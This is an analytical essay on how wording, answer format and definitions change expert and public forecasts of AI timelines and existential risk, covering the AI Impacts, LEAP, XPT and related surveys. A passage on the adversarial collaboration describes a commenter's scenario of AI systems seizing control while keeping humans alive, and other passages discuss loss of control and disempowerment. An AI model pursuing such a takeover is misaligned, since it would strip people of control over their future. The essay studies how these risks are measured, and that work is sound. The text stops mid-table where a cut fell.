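AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers contains the largest gap of this kind. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people about HLMI, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another 774 about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. They found a similar gap in both earlier surveys.

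| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are in the wrong order, because FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or arguably one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Each person answered only one of the questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but chance can't plausibly produce a gap of more than 60 years in three successive surveys.

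The exact size of the gap is not very reliable. About half of the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, so the 2116 figure depends on extending their fitted curves far beyond their answers. But the two milestones are also in the wrong order at much earlier dates. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the aggregate forecast reached a 10% chance by 2027 for HLMI but only by 2037 for FAOL.

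"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" suggests several explanations for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts but does not identify the cause. For example, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This probably explains little of the gap. The HLMI curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it should be at roughly 30% in 2037, when the FAOL curve reaches 10%. If the assumption were the only difference, the FAOL group would have to believe there was about a two-thirds chance of a disaster derailing science by 2037.

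The preceding questions are a more plausible explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become automatable. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, so many respondents apparently named work like their own. When they estimated FAOL, they had just been thinking about which occupation might be last, and FAOL depends on that occupation, just as the Metaculus AGI questions depend on the last test to be passed.

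The HLMI group had no such prompt, and many of its members may never have looked for the hardest task. Respondents also estimated dates for 39 individual tasks, with around 250 answers for each. They put solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, in 2050. That is three years later than the date for HLMI, which covers every task. If HLMI includes solving such problems, its date should be no earlier than theirs. However, the difference could be chance, and some respondents may have thought that human workers can't solve these problems either, in which case HLMI doesn't require them.

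Respondents may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. If so, part of the gap reflects a real difference between two events, since capable robots may take longer to build than capable software. But a similar gap exists within office work. Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years, but they expected the occupation of AI researcher to become automatable later than any of the 39 tasks, so more than 27 years away. They may think a job also includes less obvious work, such as deciding what is worth working on.

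Some people may have forecast when employers would replace workers, instead of when they could. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this mistake in describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A respondent who spent a minute or two on the question could easily have read it the same way. But this would explain the whole gap only if researchers expected employers to keep hiring people for about 70 years to do work that machines could do better and more cheaply.

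AI Impacts could test some of these explanations by asking part of the HLMI group about the four occupations first, and by telling another part that tasks include physical work. Until then, anyone who quotes 2047 as the date when researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything should also quote 2116. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the survey for AI Impacts, combined the two sets of answers into a single date of 2073. That date reflects both wordings but doesn't show which one people understood as intended.

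### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The question's format also changed the estimates when the event stayed the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their HLMI group for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. The chance reached 50% in 2040, 17 years away, with fixed probabilities, and in 2057, 34 years away, with fixed years. Since the organisers assigned the formats at random, this gap is a framing effect.

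The gap between the two formats is also larger than the change of opinion that the survey became known for. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. That shift was real, because AI Impacts gave the two formats equal weight in both surveys, and even the format that gives later dates produced a shorter wait in 2023 (34 years) than the combined forecast did in 2022 (37 years). But if an organiser had used only fixed years in 2022 and only fixed probabilities in 2023, the change of format could have made the shift look more than twice as large.

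*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a similar effect in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. Questions that fixed the probability produced timelines 57% shorter than questions that fixed the year, compared with 50% shorter in 2023. When Zhang's team considered only respondents' characteristics, those with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. Once the team also accounted for question format, format was the only factor with a statistically significant effect.

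Nobody knows which format gives more accurate dates. One possible reason for the difference is that fixed probabilities leave no easy way to say that HLMI may never arrive. Someone who sees an 80% chance that it ever will cannot truthfully give a year for 90%. They may assume that it will arrive and date it on that basis, which would make all three of their years earlier. With fixed years, the same person can give lower probabilities. In both formats, the organisers fit a curve that eventually reaches 100%, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this misrepresents anyone who thinks HLMI might never happen.

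The 2019 survey also shows how a change of definition can hide a change of opinion, or make one appear. Its main group of 289 researchers gave 2060 as the date for machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. The same statistical method gives 2058 for the answers from 2016, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the two dates as evidence of stable opinion. But the 2016 question was about machines that do every task better and more cheaply, which is harder. If respondents noticed the difference, a nearly unchanged date for an easier event means they had come to expect slower progress. If they didn't notice, the date is weak evidence of what they expected under either definition.

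Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 of the people surveyed in 2016 the original, harder question again. Their aggregate estimate moved from 2062 to 2076, which fits with people expecting slower progress, but with so few people the shift could easily be chance. The 16-year gap between 2060 and 2076 also doesn't isolate the effect of the stricter definition, because different people answered the two versions.

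These dates reflect what researchers thought in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers a newer wave from 2024, summarises the researchers' view of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", so expected dates had probably moved earlier again.

### A date that assumes arrival

LEAP used a third format in its survey of April and May 2026. It first asked for the probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert's answer to the first part was 80%, so multiplying the probabilities from the second part by 80% gives estimates that don't assume the panel will agree.

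| By the end of | If most panelists agree before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The odds are even in the year when the middle column reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80). Linear interpolation between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065 puts that year at 2057 or 2058. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the same 80% for superforecasters, with a conditional median of 2047, so they too would reach even odds some years after that date.

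These results are rough because multiplying medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the panelists' own products. Also, a panelist who gave less than a 50% chance of agreement before 2100 would have no year before then by which they considered the odds even.

Assuming that the AI will arrive changes the estimate by about seven years. If some AI Impacts respondents made the same assumption when they saw fixed probabilities, that could explain part of the 17-year gap between the two question formats, but probably not all of it. AI Impacts' 2047 estimate comes from curves that always reach 100%, so it is more comparable to LEAP's 2050 estimate than to the late-2050s one.

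Even so, LEAP's date is surprisingly late. Its AGI doesn't have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person, while HLMI must do everything more cheaply than people. The LEAP panel also answered more than two years after AI Impacts' respondents. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' general AGI question was November 2030, even though that question requires a robot to build a model car. LEAP's requirement that most panelists agree may add some years, since people could go on disputing whether AGI exists long after it does. LEAP's performance standard is also higher than HLMI's in one respect, because it compares AI with the best tenth of professionals. But neither point seems large enough to explain a gap of more than 25 years with Metaculus, so much of that gap is probably due to different beliefs in the two groups.

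The date is also harder to use because the footnote in the institute's write-up defines AGI differently from the survey. The footnote's standard is top human performance, which is harder to beat than the survey's standard of a professional at the 90th percentile. But the footnote sets no cost limit, doesn't require success in every occupation, and dates AGI from when the system performs well enough, whether or not anyone agrees that it is AGI. Neither definition implies the other, so a reader can't tell whether the footnote's version should come earlier or later.

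The same experts gave a much earlier date for a narrower event. Their median was 2030 for the first AI model to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The experts' median date for an AGI that most of them recognise is about 20 years later, even assuming that one ever arrives. The AGI question covers every office occupation in the economy rather than one kind of work, so we should expect this gap from people who read both questions carefully.

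### Estimates from late 2026

Forecasts published in October and November 2026 are mostly much earlier than these, but they concern several different events. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters concentrate on a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which they describe in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work and in another as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The second description is harder to satisfy in at least one way, because an AI could replace every accountant without being better than the best one.

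The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. In a November debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave separate answers about full automation and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of the AI company Anthropic in *The AI expectations gap*.

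| Event | Who answered | When (2026) | Format | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Six forecasters at the AI Futures Project | November | Likely year, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The same six | November | Probability by a date | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Superhuman AI | Sentinel | November | Single date | About 2028 |
| An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Ege Erdil | November | Probability by a date | About 20% before 2029 |
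| Full automation | Ege Erdil | November | Median year | 2040 |
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | US adults | October | Share of people who expect it | 39% by 2030 |
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | Anthropic staff | October | Share of people who expect it | 91% by 2030 |
| Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | LEAP experts | April–May | Probability of agreement, then a conditional year | Roughly even odds by 2057 or 2058 |

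Erdil's two answers show most clearly how estimates change with the event being forecast, because one person gave both at the same time. Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of AI surpassing every expert within about two years, but also expects another 14 years of human work. Quoting only one of these answers would give a different impression of Erdil's views than quoting only the other. The answers are consistent because an intelligence explosion might never happen, and full automation presumably needs robots and factories as well as software.

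The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public on Nobel-level discoveries reflects a difference in belief, since both groups answered about the same event. But the percentages are shares of people, so 91% doesn't mean staff think such a discovery is 91% likely. Each person in that 91% could think it only slightly more likely than not.

Sacher and colleagues also asked people how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said at least 80%, compared with 5% of American workers. Part of this gap must come from different beliefs about AI, but the two groups were also forecasting the automation of different jobs. A programmer and a nurse could agree completely about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different answers.

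When the same people forecast the same event at different times, changes in their estimates reflect changes in their beliefs. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later, he and his colleagues all thought it likely to arrive during 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

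Readers of the project's updates can easily misjudge such changes, because the updates emphasise different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) led with the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had just moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Comparing the mid-2028 date in the first update with the 2027 date in November would probably understate how much Kokotajlo's view had changed. The dates are perhaps a year apart, but the November date is for replacing the best researchers, which is probably harder than replacing programmers.

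The forecast for 2027 also assumes no large, deliberate slowdown in AI development, although Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a slower pace. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall probability is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. Another forecaster who agreed about the technology but saw a 50% chance of such a slowdown would arrive at 35%.

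Erdil and the AI Futures Project forecast different events and also hold different beliefs, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much each difference contributes to the gap. Top-Expert-Dominating AI and Erdil's superhuman AI are similar outcomes, except that Erdil's 20% covers only AI that arrives through an intelligence explosion. To match even the AI Futures Project's lowest figure, 35%, Erdil would have to assign at least a 15% chance to such AI arriving before 2029 without an explosion. Progress that fast is hard to imagine unless AI speeds up its own development. Erdil's forecast also allows an extra year, so the gap would be at least as wide if the deadlines matched. Most of it is therefore probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

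How strongly Sentinel's date supports the AI Futures Project's depends on whether "superhuman AI" means an AI that outperforms researchers, one that outperforms every expert, or something more powerful still. The two forecasts also may not be independent, since forecasters who follow AI closely read many of the same reports.

How much the choice of event changes a forecaster's date depends on how fast they expect progress to be. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, even though automated AI researchers are likely to appear only in 2027, because they expect those researchers to improve AI very quickly. Their dates for the two milestones are therefore close together. Forecasters who expect robots, factories and regulation to delay full automation for years after AI outperforms the experts will give very different dates for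 those two events. The two groups could therefore agree closely in a survey about automated AI researchers but differ by decades in one about full automation.

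## How far risk estimates move with the question

Estimates of how likely AI is to destroy or disempower humanity also depend on how the question is asked. Describing the cause differently has shifted the answers by a few percentage points, while changing the answer format has shifted them by a factor of more than half a million.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, two of which had also appeared in the 2022 survey.

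| Cause named in the question | Survey | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
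| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

Human extinction through loss of control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists could also use an obedient AI to design a virus, for example. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, yet in 2023 its median estimate was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher.

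Different people answered the two versions, so the gap could be chance. Dividing it by its standard error gives

z = (19.4 − 16.2) / √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = 3.2 / 1.19 = 2.7.

If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7 surveys out of 1,000. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but that survey had so few respondents that chance would produce such a gap about 8% of the time (z = 1.75). Pooling the two surveys gives a z of about 3.2, so the wording probably did affect the answers.

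The medians make the effect look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Of the 661 people asked about loss of control in 2023, 51.4% gave at least 10%. If ten of them had answered below 10% instead, the median would have fallen below 10% too. The mean, which rose by about a fifth, is a better guide to the size of the effect.

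### Why the narrower question got higher answers

The conjunction fallacy is one possible explanation, since loss of control is a familiar and plausible way AI could cause extinction. But the phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" also seems to presuppose that such systems will exist and people can't control them. A respondent might read the question as "If we can't control them, how likely are they to destroy us?" and correctly give a higher number. This misreading is hard to tell apart from the fallacy, because Tversky and Kahneman thought people commit the fallacy by focusing on the same conditional probability.

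Some respondents may also not have seen the events as nested. They could have read "AI advances" as the next few years of research and "future advanced AI systems" as much more powerful machines. Someone who would blame a disaster on careless companies might deny that AI advances caused it but accept that a failure to control AI did.

Grace and colleagues could narrow the explanations by asking another group about "future AI advances, through loss of control or in any other way". This wording mentions loss of control without narrowing the event or assuming that control fails. If the group's mean were close to 19%, the reminder of that possibility alone would be enough to explain the gap.

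The 100-year limit made little difference. It lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance (z = 1.7), and left the median at 5%. Researchers may think AI that endangers humanity will arrive within decades and do its damage soon afterwards. Or they may have paid little attention to the deadline, as ordinary forecasters did with the question about the Syrian government. A fourth version with a 20-year limit would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

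### The two parts of "extinction or disempowerment"

All three versions join two outcomes with "or". Suppose Ana and Ben both answer 10%. Ana gives 9% to AI killing everyone and 1% to people surviving but disempowered, while Ben gives the reverse. Ana might want governments to concentrate on defences against engineered diseases, while Ben might worry more about handing institutions to machines.

Readers can't work out this split from the survey, and its write-up makes the second outcome easy to miss. The heading above the results is a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and a table caption calls the answers "the probability that AI causes human extinction". Someone who relies on either would report a 5% chance of extinction, although the respondents gave 5% to extinction or a comparably bad outcome.

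Respondents must also interpret the word "similarly" for themselves. One person may count only a future in which a few survivors live at the mercy of machines, while another may also count a future in which people live comfortably but AI systems make every important decision.

Almost all the same researchers also estimated the long-run effects of HLMI, assuming it would exist at some point. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The mean across the three extinction questions, weighted by the number of respondents, was 16.6%.

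These means are hard to reconcile. If E is extinction or disempowerment and H is the arrival of HLMI, then

P(E) = P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H).

If the 9% covers all of E given H, the overall figure can reach 16.6% only if the risk exceeds 16.6% in worlds where HLMI never arrives. Few researchers can believe that less capable AI is so much more dangerous.

Some respondents may not consider disempowerment extremely bad, in which case the 9% leaves out part of E. The answer format probably matters too. People who must divide 100% among five outcomes have less room for a high figure, and an equal split would give each outcome 20%, whereas someone with no idea may answer 50% when asked about a single outcome. The medians were about the same in both formats, so most of the difference must come from people who gave high answers to the extinction questions. Since each person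 answered both kinds of question, AI Impacts could check how many contradicted themselves.

### Extinction and catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had separate questions about extinction and catastrophe. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters and experts on various threats made forecasts, discussed them and tried to persuade each other.

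The table's figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The AI figures appear in a later report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
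| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The experts in the AI rows are AI experts, while those in the other rows include specialists in nuclear war and disease. A reader looking for a single figure for "the risk to humanity" could take either 20% or 0.38% from the same tournament, and the first is more than 50 times the second. How much the two groups appear to disagree also depends on the event. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe from any cause, but eight times theirs for extinction from AI.

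Separate questions also help show where forecasters disagree about AI. Dividing the median chance of extinction by the median chance of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe would be to cause extinction, which is 25% for AI experts and 18% for superforecasters. The estimates are rough because they divide medians and assume that extinction would happen fast enough to count as a catastrophe. The two groups seem to have disagreed much less about this likelihood than about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

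Even people who know the tournament well can confuse its figures. Ezra Karger, who helped run it, did so in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He first correctly gave 6% and 1% as the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause. Later, speaking from memory, he gave the same two numbers for extinction from AI, which is double the AI experts' actual estimate and 2.6 times the superforecasters'.

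The ratio of eight also depends on who took part, so it doesn't measure how far AI expertise changes a person's estimate. According to the tournament's report, as quoted by a reader commenting on its announcement, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader notes that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

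### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers first showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then answered in the form "1 in X".

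| Extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", after examples | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

This framing effect is far larger than the 17-year gap between the two question formats in AI Impacts' timeline survey. Many of the graduates apparently had no particular number in mind. They considered extinction unlikely and chose a number that looked small on the scale in front of them. On a percentage scale, 2% looks small, but a person who has just read about lightning and presidents might express the same feeling with a number in the millions.

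In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains why these estimates can vary so widely. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania can still rule out a few thousand or several billion, which limits the error, but nothing similar limits how small the probability of extinction could be.

The graduates' comparison of the two risks changed much less. AI accounted for about 40% of the total risk (2 out of 5) when they answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. These ratios of medians are only approximate, but they suggest that the survey is better evidence of how people rank risks than of how large they think the risks are.

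The lower figures aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a median of 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, to extinction from natural causes alone by 2100. The graduates' answer of 1 in 15 million is about 650 times lower, even though it covers all causes. Answering in percentages may have raised the superforecasters' figure, but they were willing to enter very small percentages.

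The follow-up also changed the answer format and the examples at once. A reader of the announcement suggested separating their effects by showing some people rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others more common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five. If only the people who saw rare events gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible, and question writers could use "1 in X" without much worry.

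No replication with AI researchers or superforecasters seems to have been published. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of its experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues note that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher figures, which suggests that further examples wouldn't lower their answers drastically. Both expectations are reasonable, but the researchers who had thought more also answered in percentages, so their higher figures are weak evidence of how they would answer in odds.

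If odds and examples made AI experts' answers ten times lower, a much smaller drop than the one among the graduates, their 3% estimate for extinction would become 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger said in the 2024 interview that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such low probabilities well and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

### One disagreement measured in several ways

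In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran what they call an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, and the 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and summarising each other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024.

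| Event | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes at least one of a broader set of harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe had hardly narrowed. The sceptics' median started at 0.1% and the concerned participants' at 25%, and several concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited governments' reaction to GPT-4 rather than the sceptics' arguments. Yet the groups were only ten percentage points apart on a broader set of harms caused by AI, which included human extinction, the human population halving, and average wellbeing falling below 4 out of 10.

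Karger interprets this as evidence that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. Other answers support this interpretation. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

But the question about the next 1,000 years changed both the deadline and the harms, so it can't show how much each contributed. A rough calculation helps. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the millennium, the chance of one of these harms in the 77 years to 2100 would be

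1 − 0.7^(77/1,000) = 0.027,

or about 2.7%. That is more than 20 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The remaining difference must come from the broader list of harms, from an expectation that the danger will grow after 2100, or from the format. The 30% and 40% are totals for several mutually exclusive outcomes, and unpacking an event usually raises such totals. Asking both groups about the same broad list by 2100, and about existential catastrophe over 1,000 years, would separate the deadline from the event.

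Participants with similar total risk estimates can also be worried about different outcomes. A sceptic's 30% could come mainly from the chance of low wellbeing in the 2700s, while a concerned participant's 40% could come mainly from the chance of extinction in the 2050s.

The study's definition of an existential catastrophe was controversial. It required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project estimated that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI taking power. He thought AI systems could seize control, keep some humans alive and run a booming economy. People would permanently lose control of their future, but neither the population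 nor the economy would fall low enough to meet the definition. Someone with his view who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% under the study's definition would put the probability of catastrophic AI takeover in general at about 40%.

The institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find satisfactory resolution criteria for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia. Its concerned advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. It had also asked about 60% of humanity dying, to see whether estimates would differ for a less extreme event. The concerned group's median rose from 20% to 32%, so the stricter definition left out a substantial part of what they feared. But this check doesn't fully answer the objection, because the 60% question also excludes a takeover that kills few people.

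The commenter suggested a criterion based on whether the AI systems in control had the power to kill or torture humans easily. He would apply it only to AI that people hadn't meant to put in charge, or whose goals turned out to be badly wrong. His version is closer to what "disempowerment" means in the AI Impacts questions, but someone would have to judge what the AI systems could do and what their creators had intended. The study's population and economic limits are easier to check, at least in principle, though nobody could confirm a million-year collapse while it was still happening.

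### Conditions inside the question

Many risk questions tell respondents to assume something. How much this changes their answers depends on how likely they think the assumption is and how different the risk would be if it were false. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave a median probability of 88% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the other group gave 90%. If existential catastrophe requires such AI, assuming its arrival would raise the concerned group's risk estimate only from 20% to about 23% (0.20 / 0.88). Carlsmith was less sure that dangerous systems would be feasible by 2070, so assuming they are would raise his estimate from 5% to 8%.

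Assumptions about the pace of progress can have a larger effect. LEAP's median expert put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If these figures were reported without the assumptions, they could look like a disagreement nearly as wide as the one in the tournament, where superforecasters gave a similar event 2.13% and AI experts gave it 12%.

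*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) contains some of the highest recent estimates. In March 2026, attendees at a Harvard University event estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded AI development" before and after a talk by Nate Soares and a debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

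The wording was the same both times, so it can't explain the rise. The talk and debate probably persuaded some people, although others may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, and there was no comparison group. Most of the movement came from people who knew little about the topic, 60% of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. No self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

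Comparing the 70% with the 5% median from AI Impacts is much less informative. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI destroying humanity, and they were estimating the risk if nobody slows or restricts AI. The AI researchers were estimating the risk with whatever laws, pauses and safety work they expected. Suppose an attendee gives 70% if development is unimpeded and 20% if governments intervene, and thinks each equally likely. The attendee's overall estimate is

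0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%.

Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will intervene, but agrees about the danger with and without intervention, would arrive at 25%. Both people would give the same answer to the Harvard question.

Verbal answers are even harder to compare with these numbers. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* mentions an earlier survey in which an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". Some of those respondents might have answered 2% if asked for a percentage, as the median college graduate did, and others might have answered 1 in 30 million.

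## Question designs that separate timing, mechanism and outcome

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 70% if nobody restricts it and 20% if governments intervene tells us more than someone who only answers 45%. Several research teams have built surveys on this principle, asking how likely a condition is and, separately, what would follow if it held.

### A probability for each scenario, then outcomes

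For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that LEAP also uses. They then forecast the American economy under each scenario, and again without assuming one.

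| Economists' answers | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| Median forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by the scenarios' probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%,

which matches the forecast economists gave directly. This check is rough because it combines averages with medians. Karger and colleagues also checked each person's answers and invited people who had contradicted themselves to revise them.

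The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress but expected the economy to respond slowly, so the 2.5% alone could be misread as a forecast that AI will stall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, lists their reasons for expecting a slow response, including slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

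Separate answers also make surveys easier to compare. The median economist in LEAP's shortened survey gave rapid progress twice the probability that the median economist in the full survey did. But their growth forecasts under that scenario were close, at 3.0% and 3.3%, and both groups forecast 2.5% overall. The two groups therefore disagreed about how likely rapid progress is, but hardly at all about its effect on growth by 2030.

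### How the variance decomposition works

A 2025 analysis by Cunningham concluded that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the growth forecasts into four parts. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one because respondents had given a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast.

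They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.0%, give or take 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.4%, give or take 0.6 |

The "give or take" figures are standard deviations. On average, the two give rapid progress a 25% chance. The first part of the variance is each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario:

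0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.

The second part is disagreement within a scenario. A expects two points more growth than B if progress is rapid and 0.4 points less if it isn't. Weighting these gaps by how likely each person thinks the scenarios are gives 0.19 for this part.

The rest of the variance comes from the difference between the scenarios. The pair's weighted average forecast is 7.6% growth with rapid progress and 2.24% without it, so this share is

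0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39.

This 5.39 is 89% of the total of 6.05. Most of it, 4.74, comes from A and B both being uncertain which scenario will happen. The remaining 0.65, or 11% of the total, comes from their disagreement about AI, because A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does.

| Source of variance | Imaginary pair | Economists' growth forecasts for 2030 |
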